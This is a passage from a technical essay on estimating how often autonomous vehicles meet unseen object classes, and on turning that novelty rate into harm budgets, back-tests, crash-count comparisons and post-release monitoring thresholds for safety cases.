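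The same idea can be used to estimate the missing mass without upload probabilities. The team lists the known classes from the triggered clips of earlier driving, then takes a random sample of later encounters and counts the classes that appear in it exactly once and are not on the list. If a sample of 50,000 contains one such class, the estimate is 20 per million. The upper limit is much higher, about 110 per million, because the random sample covers the equivalent of only 1,000 miles.

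### New kinds of object entering traffic

Even a perfect record of past traffic goes out of date. Suppose that a new classes enter traffic each year and the vehicles record n encounters a year. A new class that accounts for a share q of encounters stays unseen for 1/(nq) years on average, and adds q to the missing mass during that time. Together the new classes keep the missing mass at an average of at least

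a × 1/(nq) × q = a/n.

The share q cancels because a more common new class adds more to the missing mass but for a shorter time. The formula also does not depend on the mileage already in the log. With two new classes and a million encounters a year, the floor is 2 per million encounters, or one encounter with an unseen class every 10,000 miles if the vehicle drives 20,000 miles a year. The forecast with a tail index of 0.2 gave a lower rate, one in 66,000 miles, for a log of two million miles. The vehicle would never reach that rate at this annual mileage.

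Recording more miles each year lowers the floor per mile. If two new classes appear each year, a fleet that records 100,000 miles a day would have a first encounter with a new class about once every 18 million miles, which is still two a year. If recording stops, the missing mass grows. If each new class makes up one encounter in a million, the example log's missing mass of 12 per million would double in six years.

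The Good–Turing estimate largely misses this floor in a long log. If a vehicle has a million encounters a year for ten years, and two new classes arrive each year that each account for 5 encounters per million, the log will contain on average 0.4 recent arrivals met exactly once. Dividing by the ten million encounters gives 0.04 per million, but the arrivals actually contribute 2 per million to the missing mass. Dividing the number of classes first met in the past year by that year's encounters gives a better estimate, though this count also includes old classes that the vehicle has only just met.

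The dates of encounters can show that a new object type has begun to appear on the roads. If conditions had not changed, the chance that all six encounters with a class would fall in the last quarter of the log is one in 4,096. The encounters should come from several trips, since one spilled load could produce the same pattern.

Driverless cars are an example of a new kind of road user that earlier recordings could not contain. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco recorded at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, a number that the fire department later raised to 74. In some cases a robotaxi stopped when it could not handle a situation. Koopman and Widen use these incidents to argue for broader definitions of safety, but the incidents also show that driverless cars had become part of the city's traffic. If classes are based on how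 a vehicle should respond, a stopped car with no driver to wave on probably deserves its own class, and a list that has only "car" would not capture the change.

### Back-testing on held-out data

A team can test all of these assumptions together by hiding part of its data, predicting how many encounters in that part will involve classes absent from the rest, and then counting how many do. In a test by date, the hidden part is the most recent driving. Suppose the first 16,000 miles of the example log contain 800,000 encounters and 11 singletons. The estimated rate of encounters with new classes is 13.75 per million, so the last 200,000 encounters should include about 2.75 of them.

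This is a weak test. If the estimate were right, seven or more such encounters would occur about 2 per cent of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for failure. But if the true rate were three times the estimate, the count would still be below seven 28 per cent of the time. Repeating the test with successively later cut-off dates, and adding up the predictions and the results, uses more of the log. With a tail index of 0.2, about 15 new classes should appear in the example log between 5,000 and 20,000 miles.

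Pananjady and colleagues use a similar comparison to choose the length of their window. They compute the estimate on the first third of the sequence, compare it with the share of new observations in the last third, and choose the shortest window for which the two agree closely enough. Leaving out the middle third would also be good for driving data, because it separates the two parts. But their tolerance is too loose for a driving log. With a million encounters, it would allow a difference of about 1,700 per million even at the shortest window, more than 100 times the estimate.

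The class rule has to stay fixed during the test. If annotators learned to recognise a class only from the later data and then relabelled the earlier data, the test would count the class as already known. If they did not relabel it, an object previously labelled "debris" would look new.

A test by place hides the data from one city, here city B. City A's data alone predict 9/950,000 × 50,000, or about 0.5, encounters in city B's data with classes unseen in city A. City B's data contain at least five such encounters, counting the three singletons and both encounters with the doubleton. The prediction is about ten times too low, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

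Repeating this for each city gives ratios of observed to predicted novelty that a team can use to adjust its forecast for a city it has never driven in. If the next city is no different in kind from the others, its ratio will exceed all the ratios from k tested cities with probability 1/(k + 1). Five cities therefore give only about 83 per cent confidence that the next ratio will not exceed the largest so far, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 cities. If a company starts in the easiest cities, the next city's ratio will probably be higher than this calculation implies.

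If a back-test finds too many new encounters, either an assumption is false or the excess is a rare chance result. The distribution of the extra encounters gives some evidence about which assumption is false, but the test does not identify it.

| Where the extra new encounters fall | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| On a few trips | Clustering | Whether the prediction holds when counting by trip |
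| In one city or type of road | A different mix of places | Whether weighting by place removes the gap |
| On many trips, but only after a certain date | A new kind of object | Whether records outside the log show when it appeared |
| Just after a software or labelling change | Selective recording or a changed class rule | Whether the random sample shows the same rise |

Finding fewer new encounters than predicted can also signal a problem. False singletons raise the prediction, and a trigger that has become less sensitive lowers the count. A prediction that is too high or too low does not show that the method would fail on data collected differently. If the team corrects the estimate until it fits the hidden data, those data can no longer test it, so the team needs fresh data to check the correction.

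Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the test covers only changes that happened while the log was being recorded. A back-test on San Francisco data that ended before the first driverless cars arrived could have passed without giving any warning of them.

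## From a rate of new objects to a claim about harm

Even a novelty rate that passes every back-test counts meetings with unrecorded objects, and most of these meetings end with the vehicle driving past. A safety argument needs a rate of harm, which is the product of two quantities:

harm per mile = novelty rate × h,

where h is the chance that a novel encounter, one with an unseen class, causes the harm in question.

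Suppose a team allows unseen classes to cause one fatal crash per billion miles. That is a strict budget. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, put the American fatality rate for 2013 at about 11 per billion miles. The novelty rate of the example log is 0.0006 per mile, so h can be at most

0.000000001 / 0.0006 = 1/600,000.

The table repeats this calculation for other novelty rates from earlier sections.

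| Situation | Miles per encounter | Largest share of encounters that may be fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Example log, estimate | 1,700 | 1 in 600,000 |
| Example log, upper limit from the standard error | 910 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 2,000,000 miles, tail index 0.2 | 66,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 2,000,000 miles, tail index 0.8 | 4,200 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Example log, including classes met once or twice | 490 | 1 in 2 million |

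The last row is for a team that doubts that one or two recordings are enough to prepare a vehicle for a class. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model supports that doubt. If the vehicle handles barely recorded classes no better than unseen ones, both groups have to share the budget.

### Weighting new objects by danger

Unseen classes differ greatly in danger. A new kind of street sculpture stays on the pavement, but a loose horse may run into the road. The value of h is an average over all unseen classes, weighted by how often the vehicle meets each one.

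A team can put the differences into the estimate itself. The leave-one-out argument still works if each hidden singleton counts as its own chance of harm, h(i), instead of as 1:

estimated harm per encounter = (1/N) × the sum of h(i) over the singletons.

Suppose nine of the 12 singletons in the example log are harmless, and each of the other three would cause a fatal crash in one of every 10,000 encounters. These probabilities sum to 0.0003, which gives an estimate of 15 fatal crashes per billion miles, 15 times the budget. This estimate depends on just three objects, so it is much less certain than the estimated novelty rate.

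The values h(i) must describe a vehicle that has never trained on the class, because the hidden singleton represents an object the vehicle has not yet met. Engineers can approximate this by removing the class from the training data, retraining the detector and staging encounters with the object.

### Why the chance of harm is hard to measure

Splitting the harm into two factors, the rate of novel encounters and the chance that one is fatal, saves no driving if the team measures both on the road. By the rule of three, the team would need 1.8 million novel encounters without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 600,000 is fatal. At one encounter every 1,700 miles, that takes about 3 billion miles. The same 3 billion miles without a fatal crash of this kind would support the budget directly.

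Staged trials are faster, but the team can only stage encounters with objects it has thought of. The 30 rare classes in the example log could stand in for the unseen ones. If the vehicle avoided all 30 using detectors trained without them, it could still fail on almost 10 per cent of such classes. Repeating each trial a hundred times would not lower that limit, because the uncertainty comes from differences between classes.

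A team can make more progress by splitting h into steps that it can study separately. In an invented example, one novel object in 100 lies in the vehicle's path, the vehicle fails to avoid one in 100 of those, and one in 60 of the resulting collisions is fatal, so h is one in 600,000. Supporting a figure of one in 100 takes only about 300 trials without a failure.

The three steps can go wrong together, and then multiplying their average chances understates the risk. Suppose one novel encounter in 100 happens on a fast, unlit road, where each of the three chances is ten times higher than elsewhere. Multiplying the averages over all roads gives one death in about 460,000 novel encounters. The true rate is one in about 55,000, with nearly all the deaths on the unlit roads. A team should therefore multiply the steps separately for each kind of road.

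The chance of a crash is uncertain even in familiar situations. In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) calculated risk as exposure (how many times per hour a type of scenario occurs) multiplied by the probability of a crash when it does. They had 63 hours of driving data and tested a simple adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They estimated the crash probabilities by simulating scenarios similar to the recorded ones, assuming that the driver never intervenes.

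| Scenario | Times per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.0073 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 0.0019 | 0.0089 | 0.0066 |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.6 | 0.0092 | 0.043 | 0.024 |

Uncertainty about the crash probability accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variance in each risk estimate. More simulation would have helped little, because the main problem was the small number of recorded scenarios. A single recording of the test car approaching a much slower vehicle at high speed visibly raised the estimated risk for that type of scenario. There are no recordings to simulate from for an unseen class of object.

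### Avoiding an object without recognising it

A vehicle can sometimes respond appropriately to an object without identifying it. Lidar shows that something solid occupies the lane even if the detector has no class for it. The detector may also give the object a wrong but adequate label. A vehicle that classifies a horse-drawn carriage as a van will probably slow down behind it.

This makes h much smaller than the share of novel objects that the detector misclassifies, but not negligible. A cable or a nail lying on the road returns too few lidar points to stand out, and detecting a solid shape doesn't reveal that it is an animal about to run. Stopping for everything isn't safe either. *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV*, a post by Foretellix, a company that verifies driving systems, describes a trade-off for pedestrians in which braking later raises the risk of hitting the pedestrian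 and braking earlier raises the risk that the car behind hits the vehicle. A vehicle that brakes hard for every unfamiliar plastic bag increases the risk of being hit from behind without any safety benefit.

Trials therefore have to record what the vehicle did, not only whether it identified the object. They should include harmless objects as well as dangerous ones, so that unnecessary braking counts towards h.

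### Counting crashes directly

The alternative is to ignore causes and count crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock concluded that vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Their best-known figure is 275 million miles without a death, which would show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe as the average American driver. This figure comes from the same single-class formula, as ln(20) divided by 10.9 deaths per billion miles. They expected existing fleets to take tens or even hundreds of years to drive such distances.

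Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is within a few million miles of that distance. Its vehicles had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. The published reduction of 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, implies that they had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas.

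The fleet's mileage does not settle the question of deaths, because the 275 million figure applies only to miles without a death. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate out fatal crashes. Testing a limit of one fatal crash per billion miles from unseen classes by counting would take 3 billion miles. At Waymo's pace between March and June 2026, when it added 50 million miles, the fleet would need almost 14 more years, assuming that no such crash has happened so far.

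Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao, Salako and colleagues developed, reduces the mileage by using what engineers already believe about the vehicle. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible death rate, and with few or no deaths in the data, the answer depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can justify. The conservative version asks for much less. The engineers state a goal g for the death rate and their confidence b that the vehicle already meets it. The method then finds, among all the distributions consistent with that statement, the one least favourable to the vehicle. For a record without deaths, this distribution puts probability b on a rate of exactly g and the rest just above the rate p that the team wants to rule out. The mileage for 95 per cent confidence is then about

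n = ln(19 × (1 − b) / b) / (p − g).

If p is the human rate and g is a hundred times lower, the formula requires 69 million miles at 90 per cent prior confidence, 273 million at 50 per cent and 476 million at 10 per cent. The 50 per cent result is almost the same as the RAND figure, so the saving at 90 per cent comes entirely from the engineers' prior confidence.

The method requires many more miles once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, it takes 79 billion miles to support a claim that a vehicle is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, at 90 per cent prior confidence, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis. A good record also doesn't transfer easily to a new software version or city. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. The new version still needs 19 million miles of its own. If they are only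 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than if they had ignored the earlier record and started with 90 per cent confidence that the new version met the goal.

### What the novelty estimate adds

The novelty rate can be estimated long before a crash count becomes useful. After 20,000 miles, the example vehicle's estimated novelty rate has a standard error of about 40 per cent, whereas a count of zero deaths over that distance rules out almost no plausible death rate.

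The rate of new objects can also help test the engineers' prior confidence. A goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers means one death in 9.2 billion miles. If the vehicle meets an unseen class every 1,700 miles, the goal implies that no more than one novel encounter in 5.5 million is fatal, even if nothing else causes a death. Engineers who claim 90 per cent confidence in the goal must be at least as confident in this limit, which they may find harder to defend than the overall figure.

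A software update does not change which objects are on the road. If the class rule is fixed and the search of the recordings is complete, the novelty rate carries over to the new version, and the team only has to measure h again. Moving to a new city changes the novelty rate, but a test by place gives some idea of how much.

Crash totals also combine many causes. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. A fleet could halve its crashes through better wheel maintenance and be no better prepared for a loose horse. The novelty rate excludes wheel failures, software faults and misread pedestrians, so it cannot replace the crash count, and a low novelty rate is no evidence that a vehicle is safe in other respects.

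### Software testing as a search for species

Software testers also have to get from a rate of new discoveries to an estimate of risk. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* treats a fuzzer's inputs as specimens and the program's distinct behaviours as species. If five behaviours each appear exactly once in a thousand inputs, the next input has about a 5/1,000 chance of producing a behaviour not seen before. An error that no input has exposed would be a new behaviour, so 5/1,000 is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes such an error.

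The same limit applies to driving. A fatal crash with an object of an unseen class is one kind of novel encounter, so the rate of such crashes cannot exceed the novelty rate. For the example log, this limit is 0.0006 per mile, which is 600,000 times the budget. The limit is valid without measuring h, but it is far too loose to use alone.

In 2021, Foretellix's *ADS residual risk* considered whether Böhme's method could automatically compute the residual risk of an automated driving system, meaning the harm that remains after testing and fixing. The post called the method promising but saw several obstacles:

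- Attackers who find a bug will use it deliberately, so security testers care little how often it would arise by chance. On the road this probability matters.
- Some bugs kill people and others make a vehicle double-park, so a count of bugs is not a measure of harm.
- Fuzzing runs unattended, but developers of driving systems spend months fixing bugs and changing the tests after each run.
- Many test results are neither clearly errors nor clearly acceptable until an engineer investigates them.

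Böhme replied that by residual risk he means the chance that the next input reveals an error, given that no earlier input has done so. He thinks this definition partly answers the objection about probability, but that the method still needs to be extended to cover severity and human intervention.

The probability objection is weaker for road objects than for fuzzing. A fuzzer's discovery rate depends on how it chooses its inputs, while a vehicle on ordinary trips meets objects as often as they occur. The missing mass therefore weights each class by its real frequency, provided that the log represents future driving. Severity is included in h, and the engineers' fixes change h but not the objects. The grey results remain a problem, because someone has to decide whether a late swerve around a sofa was a failure.

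Foretellix's other post proposes a method that does not need a count of species. Engineers look for bugs until they find few new ones, then take all the bugs from the last two weeks. They estimate each bug's frequency and severity as if they had not fixed it, multiply the two, and multiply the sum of the products by a safety factor.

This recipe measures the risk that the last two weeks of fixes removed, which can be far smaller than the risk that remains. In both of Koopman's two hypothetical worlds, surprises initially occur once per million miles, and ten million miles of testing turn up about ten new kinds. If there are 100 kinds in all, the ten found have a combined rate of one per 10 million miles, and the other kinds together occur nearly ten times as often. If there are 100,000 kinds, the ten found have a combined rate of one per 10 billion miles, and the others together occur about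 10,000 times as often. The correct safety factor is about 10 in the first world and 10,000 in the second, and the recipe gives no way to tell which applies.

Dividing the number of new kinds by the miles driven avoids the problem. Ten new kinds in ten million miles make one per million miles, which is about right in both worlds. To include severity, a team can divide the total severity of the new kinds by the miles driven. Both calculations work only for ordinary driving or for tests that reproduce its frequencies. Directed testing, which Foretellix recommends, seeks out rare bugs, so its discovery rate is not the rate on the road.

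### The part of driving that scenario tests leave out

Most developers rely on directed tests because waiting for rare events on the road takes too long. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice leaves four questions unanswered: when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether scenario tests improve safety more than ordinary miles do, and how a simulator's realism affects the result.

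They propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. If testers divide driving into types of scenario, this probability is

the sum, over all types, of (the type's share of driving × the probability of failure within it).

If the list of scenario types is incomplete, the sum is too small. Suppose the list covers all but 0.1 per cent of scenarios, and the vehicle fails in one of every ten that it leaves out. These failures add one in 10,000 to the total, even if the vehicle passes every test on the list. An estimate of the missing mass of scenario types gives the share of scenarios that the list leaves out, which the tests cannot measure.

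Zhao and colleagues also show that neither random nor directed testing is always better. Suppose a vehicle has a single fault that causes failure in a share q of real scenarios, and engineers fix it as soon as a test exposes it. After t random scenarios, the average remaining probability of failure is q × (1 − q)^t, which has the same form as one class's contribution to the missing mass. If each directed test instead exposes the fault with probability d, the average is q × (1 − d)^t, so directed testing is better only if d is greater than q.

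When a fault affects only one of n types and testers give every type the same number of tests, directed testing finds the fault sooner if that type makes up less than 1/n of driving. Otherwise ordinary driving finds it sooner. If the fault appears only with an object missing from every listed scenario, d is zero, and no number of directed tests will remove the fault.

Finding and fixing many faults may remove little risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, in which over 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of these may help less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

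Simulation can provide the trials needed to measure h, but only if its failure rate matches the rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest a check and illustrate it with invented data. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 per cent. They require at least 95 per cent confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The confidence here is 83 per cent, so the simulator fails. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios passes.

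The check works because near misses are common. If failures occurred once in 600,000 scenarios, a sample of 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain none, and a poor simulator that also produced none would pass the check. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that small road samples can mislead in this way and leave a version of the check for rare failures to later work.

### Where the number enters a safety case

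A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One of the main standards behind such arguments for automated driving is ISO 21448, Safety of the Intended Functionality, which covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the vehicle meets conditions it cannot handle. *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, Smith's account of the methods at the truck developer Kodiak, describes how the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Ordinary tests can confirm how a vehicle performs in known scenarios, so the hard part is reducing the number of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous.

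A novel encounter is an unknown scenario, and h is the chance that it is harmful. Multiplying the novelty rate by h therefore gives the rate of unknown hazardous scenarios that involve unseen object classes. Other unknown hazardous scenarios involve familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations or appearances, such as Koopman's child in a yellow raincoat among red reflections, and these need a separate estimate.

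Regulators have set a general standard and left the details to manufacturers. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, the European Commission's 2022 draft rules for highly automated vehicles required a system to be free from unreasonable risks, and a UN regulation on automated lane keeping mentions a braking car ahead and a car that cuts in as possibly critical scenarios. Any driving log contains many examples of both scenarios. Neither provision, as they describe it, sets a budget for objects that nobody has recorded, so a manufacturer has to choose one and defend it.

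An overall target can guide that choice. De Gelder and Op den Camp give the example of claiming, with 95 per cent certainty, that the death rate is below one per 10 million hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this limit equals 3.3 deaths per billion miles. One fatal crash per billion miles from unseen classes would account for about 30 per cent of it. Their method assesses whether a test covers enough variety within each type of scenario, but not whether it covers all relevant types. They suggest treating that second question as an unseen species problem, but do not attempt an estimate.

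Kodiak's probabilistic risk assessment is one way a developer might combine the numbers. For each type of scenario, it multiplies how often the truck meets it, how likely a collision then is, and how severe the collision would be. Smith says that the company compares the results with human drivers' collision rates in similar conditions and uses them to decide what to work on next. The method comes from the aerospace and nuclear industries.

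Kodiak built a simulation tool called BreakPoint to search for unknown scenarios. It adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving system and adjusts them to make a collision more likely. In one case, it took minutes to find that the truck could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles at industrial sites. Kodiak estimates that this error would have taken tens of thousands of miles to occur once on the road.

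A tool like this could help estimate h, because an unfamiliar object often reaches the planning software as an error in perception, such as a late detection or a wrong speed. Engineers can measure how the vehicle copes with such errors without knowing which object would cause them. They would still need to know how often unseen classes cause each error, which they could estimate roughly from the tests on held-out classes. A failure that arises every few tens of thousands of miles, as in the example, is too common for a budget of one fatal crash per billion miles unless almost none of those failures leads to a collision.

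Smith gives no collision rates, so outsiders can't check the result. Aurora, another developer of driverless trucks, had the engineering firm Edge Case review its whole safety case. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the review took three months, covered a sample of the evidence, and found the case well structured and in line with industry practice. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though the company says he had no part in choosing the project or influencing its findings. A reviewer of a novelty estimate would need to see the class rule, the frequency counts and the trials behind h, because a team can change the result by changing any of them.

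### Monitoring after release

The estimate describes the log, so the team has to keep checking it against what the fleet meets. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman proposes tracking how often surprises arrive. He defines a surprise as a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the designers did not know about. The idea comes from software reliability models, which use the rate at which testers find bugs to predict how many they will find next.

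Many disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system gives up, result from ordinary bugs, so an engineer has to examine each one and count only the true surprises. Koopman adds that a team has to look for surprises, including odd behaviour that did no harm. Otherwise a low count may only mean that nobody paid attention. If the rate of surprises rises, either the system has become worse at handling the unknown or the world has changed.

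Koopman says that the rate should be "acceptably low" before release but gives no number. The novelty estimate can provide one. Suppose the example vehicle's fleet drives 20,000 miles a week and compares every encounter with the class list from the original log, which the team does not change during the monitoring period. The estimate predicts 12 novel encounters a week, and the upper limit in the safety case is 22. Using the Poisson distribution, the team could set two thresholds:

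| Novel encounters in a week | Chance of at least this many if the safety case is right | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.6% at the estimated rate of 12 | Look for the cause and recompute the estimate |
| 35 | 0.6% at the upper limit of 22 | Restrict driving where the new objects appear, because the claim no longer holds |

Each threshold would give a false alarm about once in three years if the true rate equalled the rate in the middle column. The estimate of 12 a week is uncertain, and if the true rate is somewhat higher, the count will reach the lower threshold more often. Small changes are harder to notice. If the rate rose by half, to 18 a week, the count would reach 22 in only about one week in five, so the team should also add up the counts over several months. Counting by trip prevents one spilled load from pushing a week's count past a threshold.

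The threshold for harm must be much lower. Under a budget of one fatal crash involving an unrecorded type of object per billion miles, this fleet has about a one in 1,000 chance of such a crash in its first year, so a single one would be strong evidence that the true rate is above the budget. A fleet of Waymo's size, driving 200 million miles a year, would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one such crash and a 2 per cent chance of two or more, so one could be bad luck, but two would be hard to explain that way.

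Collisions with unseen classes give an earlier signal than deaths, so the team should monitor those. In the invented chain of steps, one in 10,000 novel encounters ends in a collision, fatal or not. The smaller fleet has about 620 novel encounters a year, so its chance of colliding with an unseen class in a given year is about 6 per cent. After the first such collision, the team should measure again how often the vehicle fails to avoid unfamiliar objects, even if nobody is hurt.

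Outsiders can do little of this monitoring today. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The study found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million Waymo miles. The researchers could calculate this rate only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which other companies do not have to disclose. Koopman, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), objects that overall safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases and minor incidents. To check a novelty claim, a regulator would need encounter and frequency counts as well as mileage, broken down by city and date.
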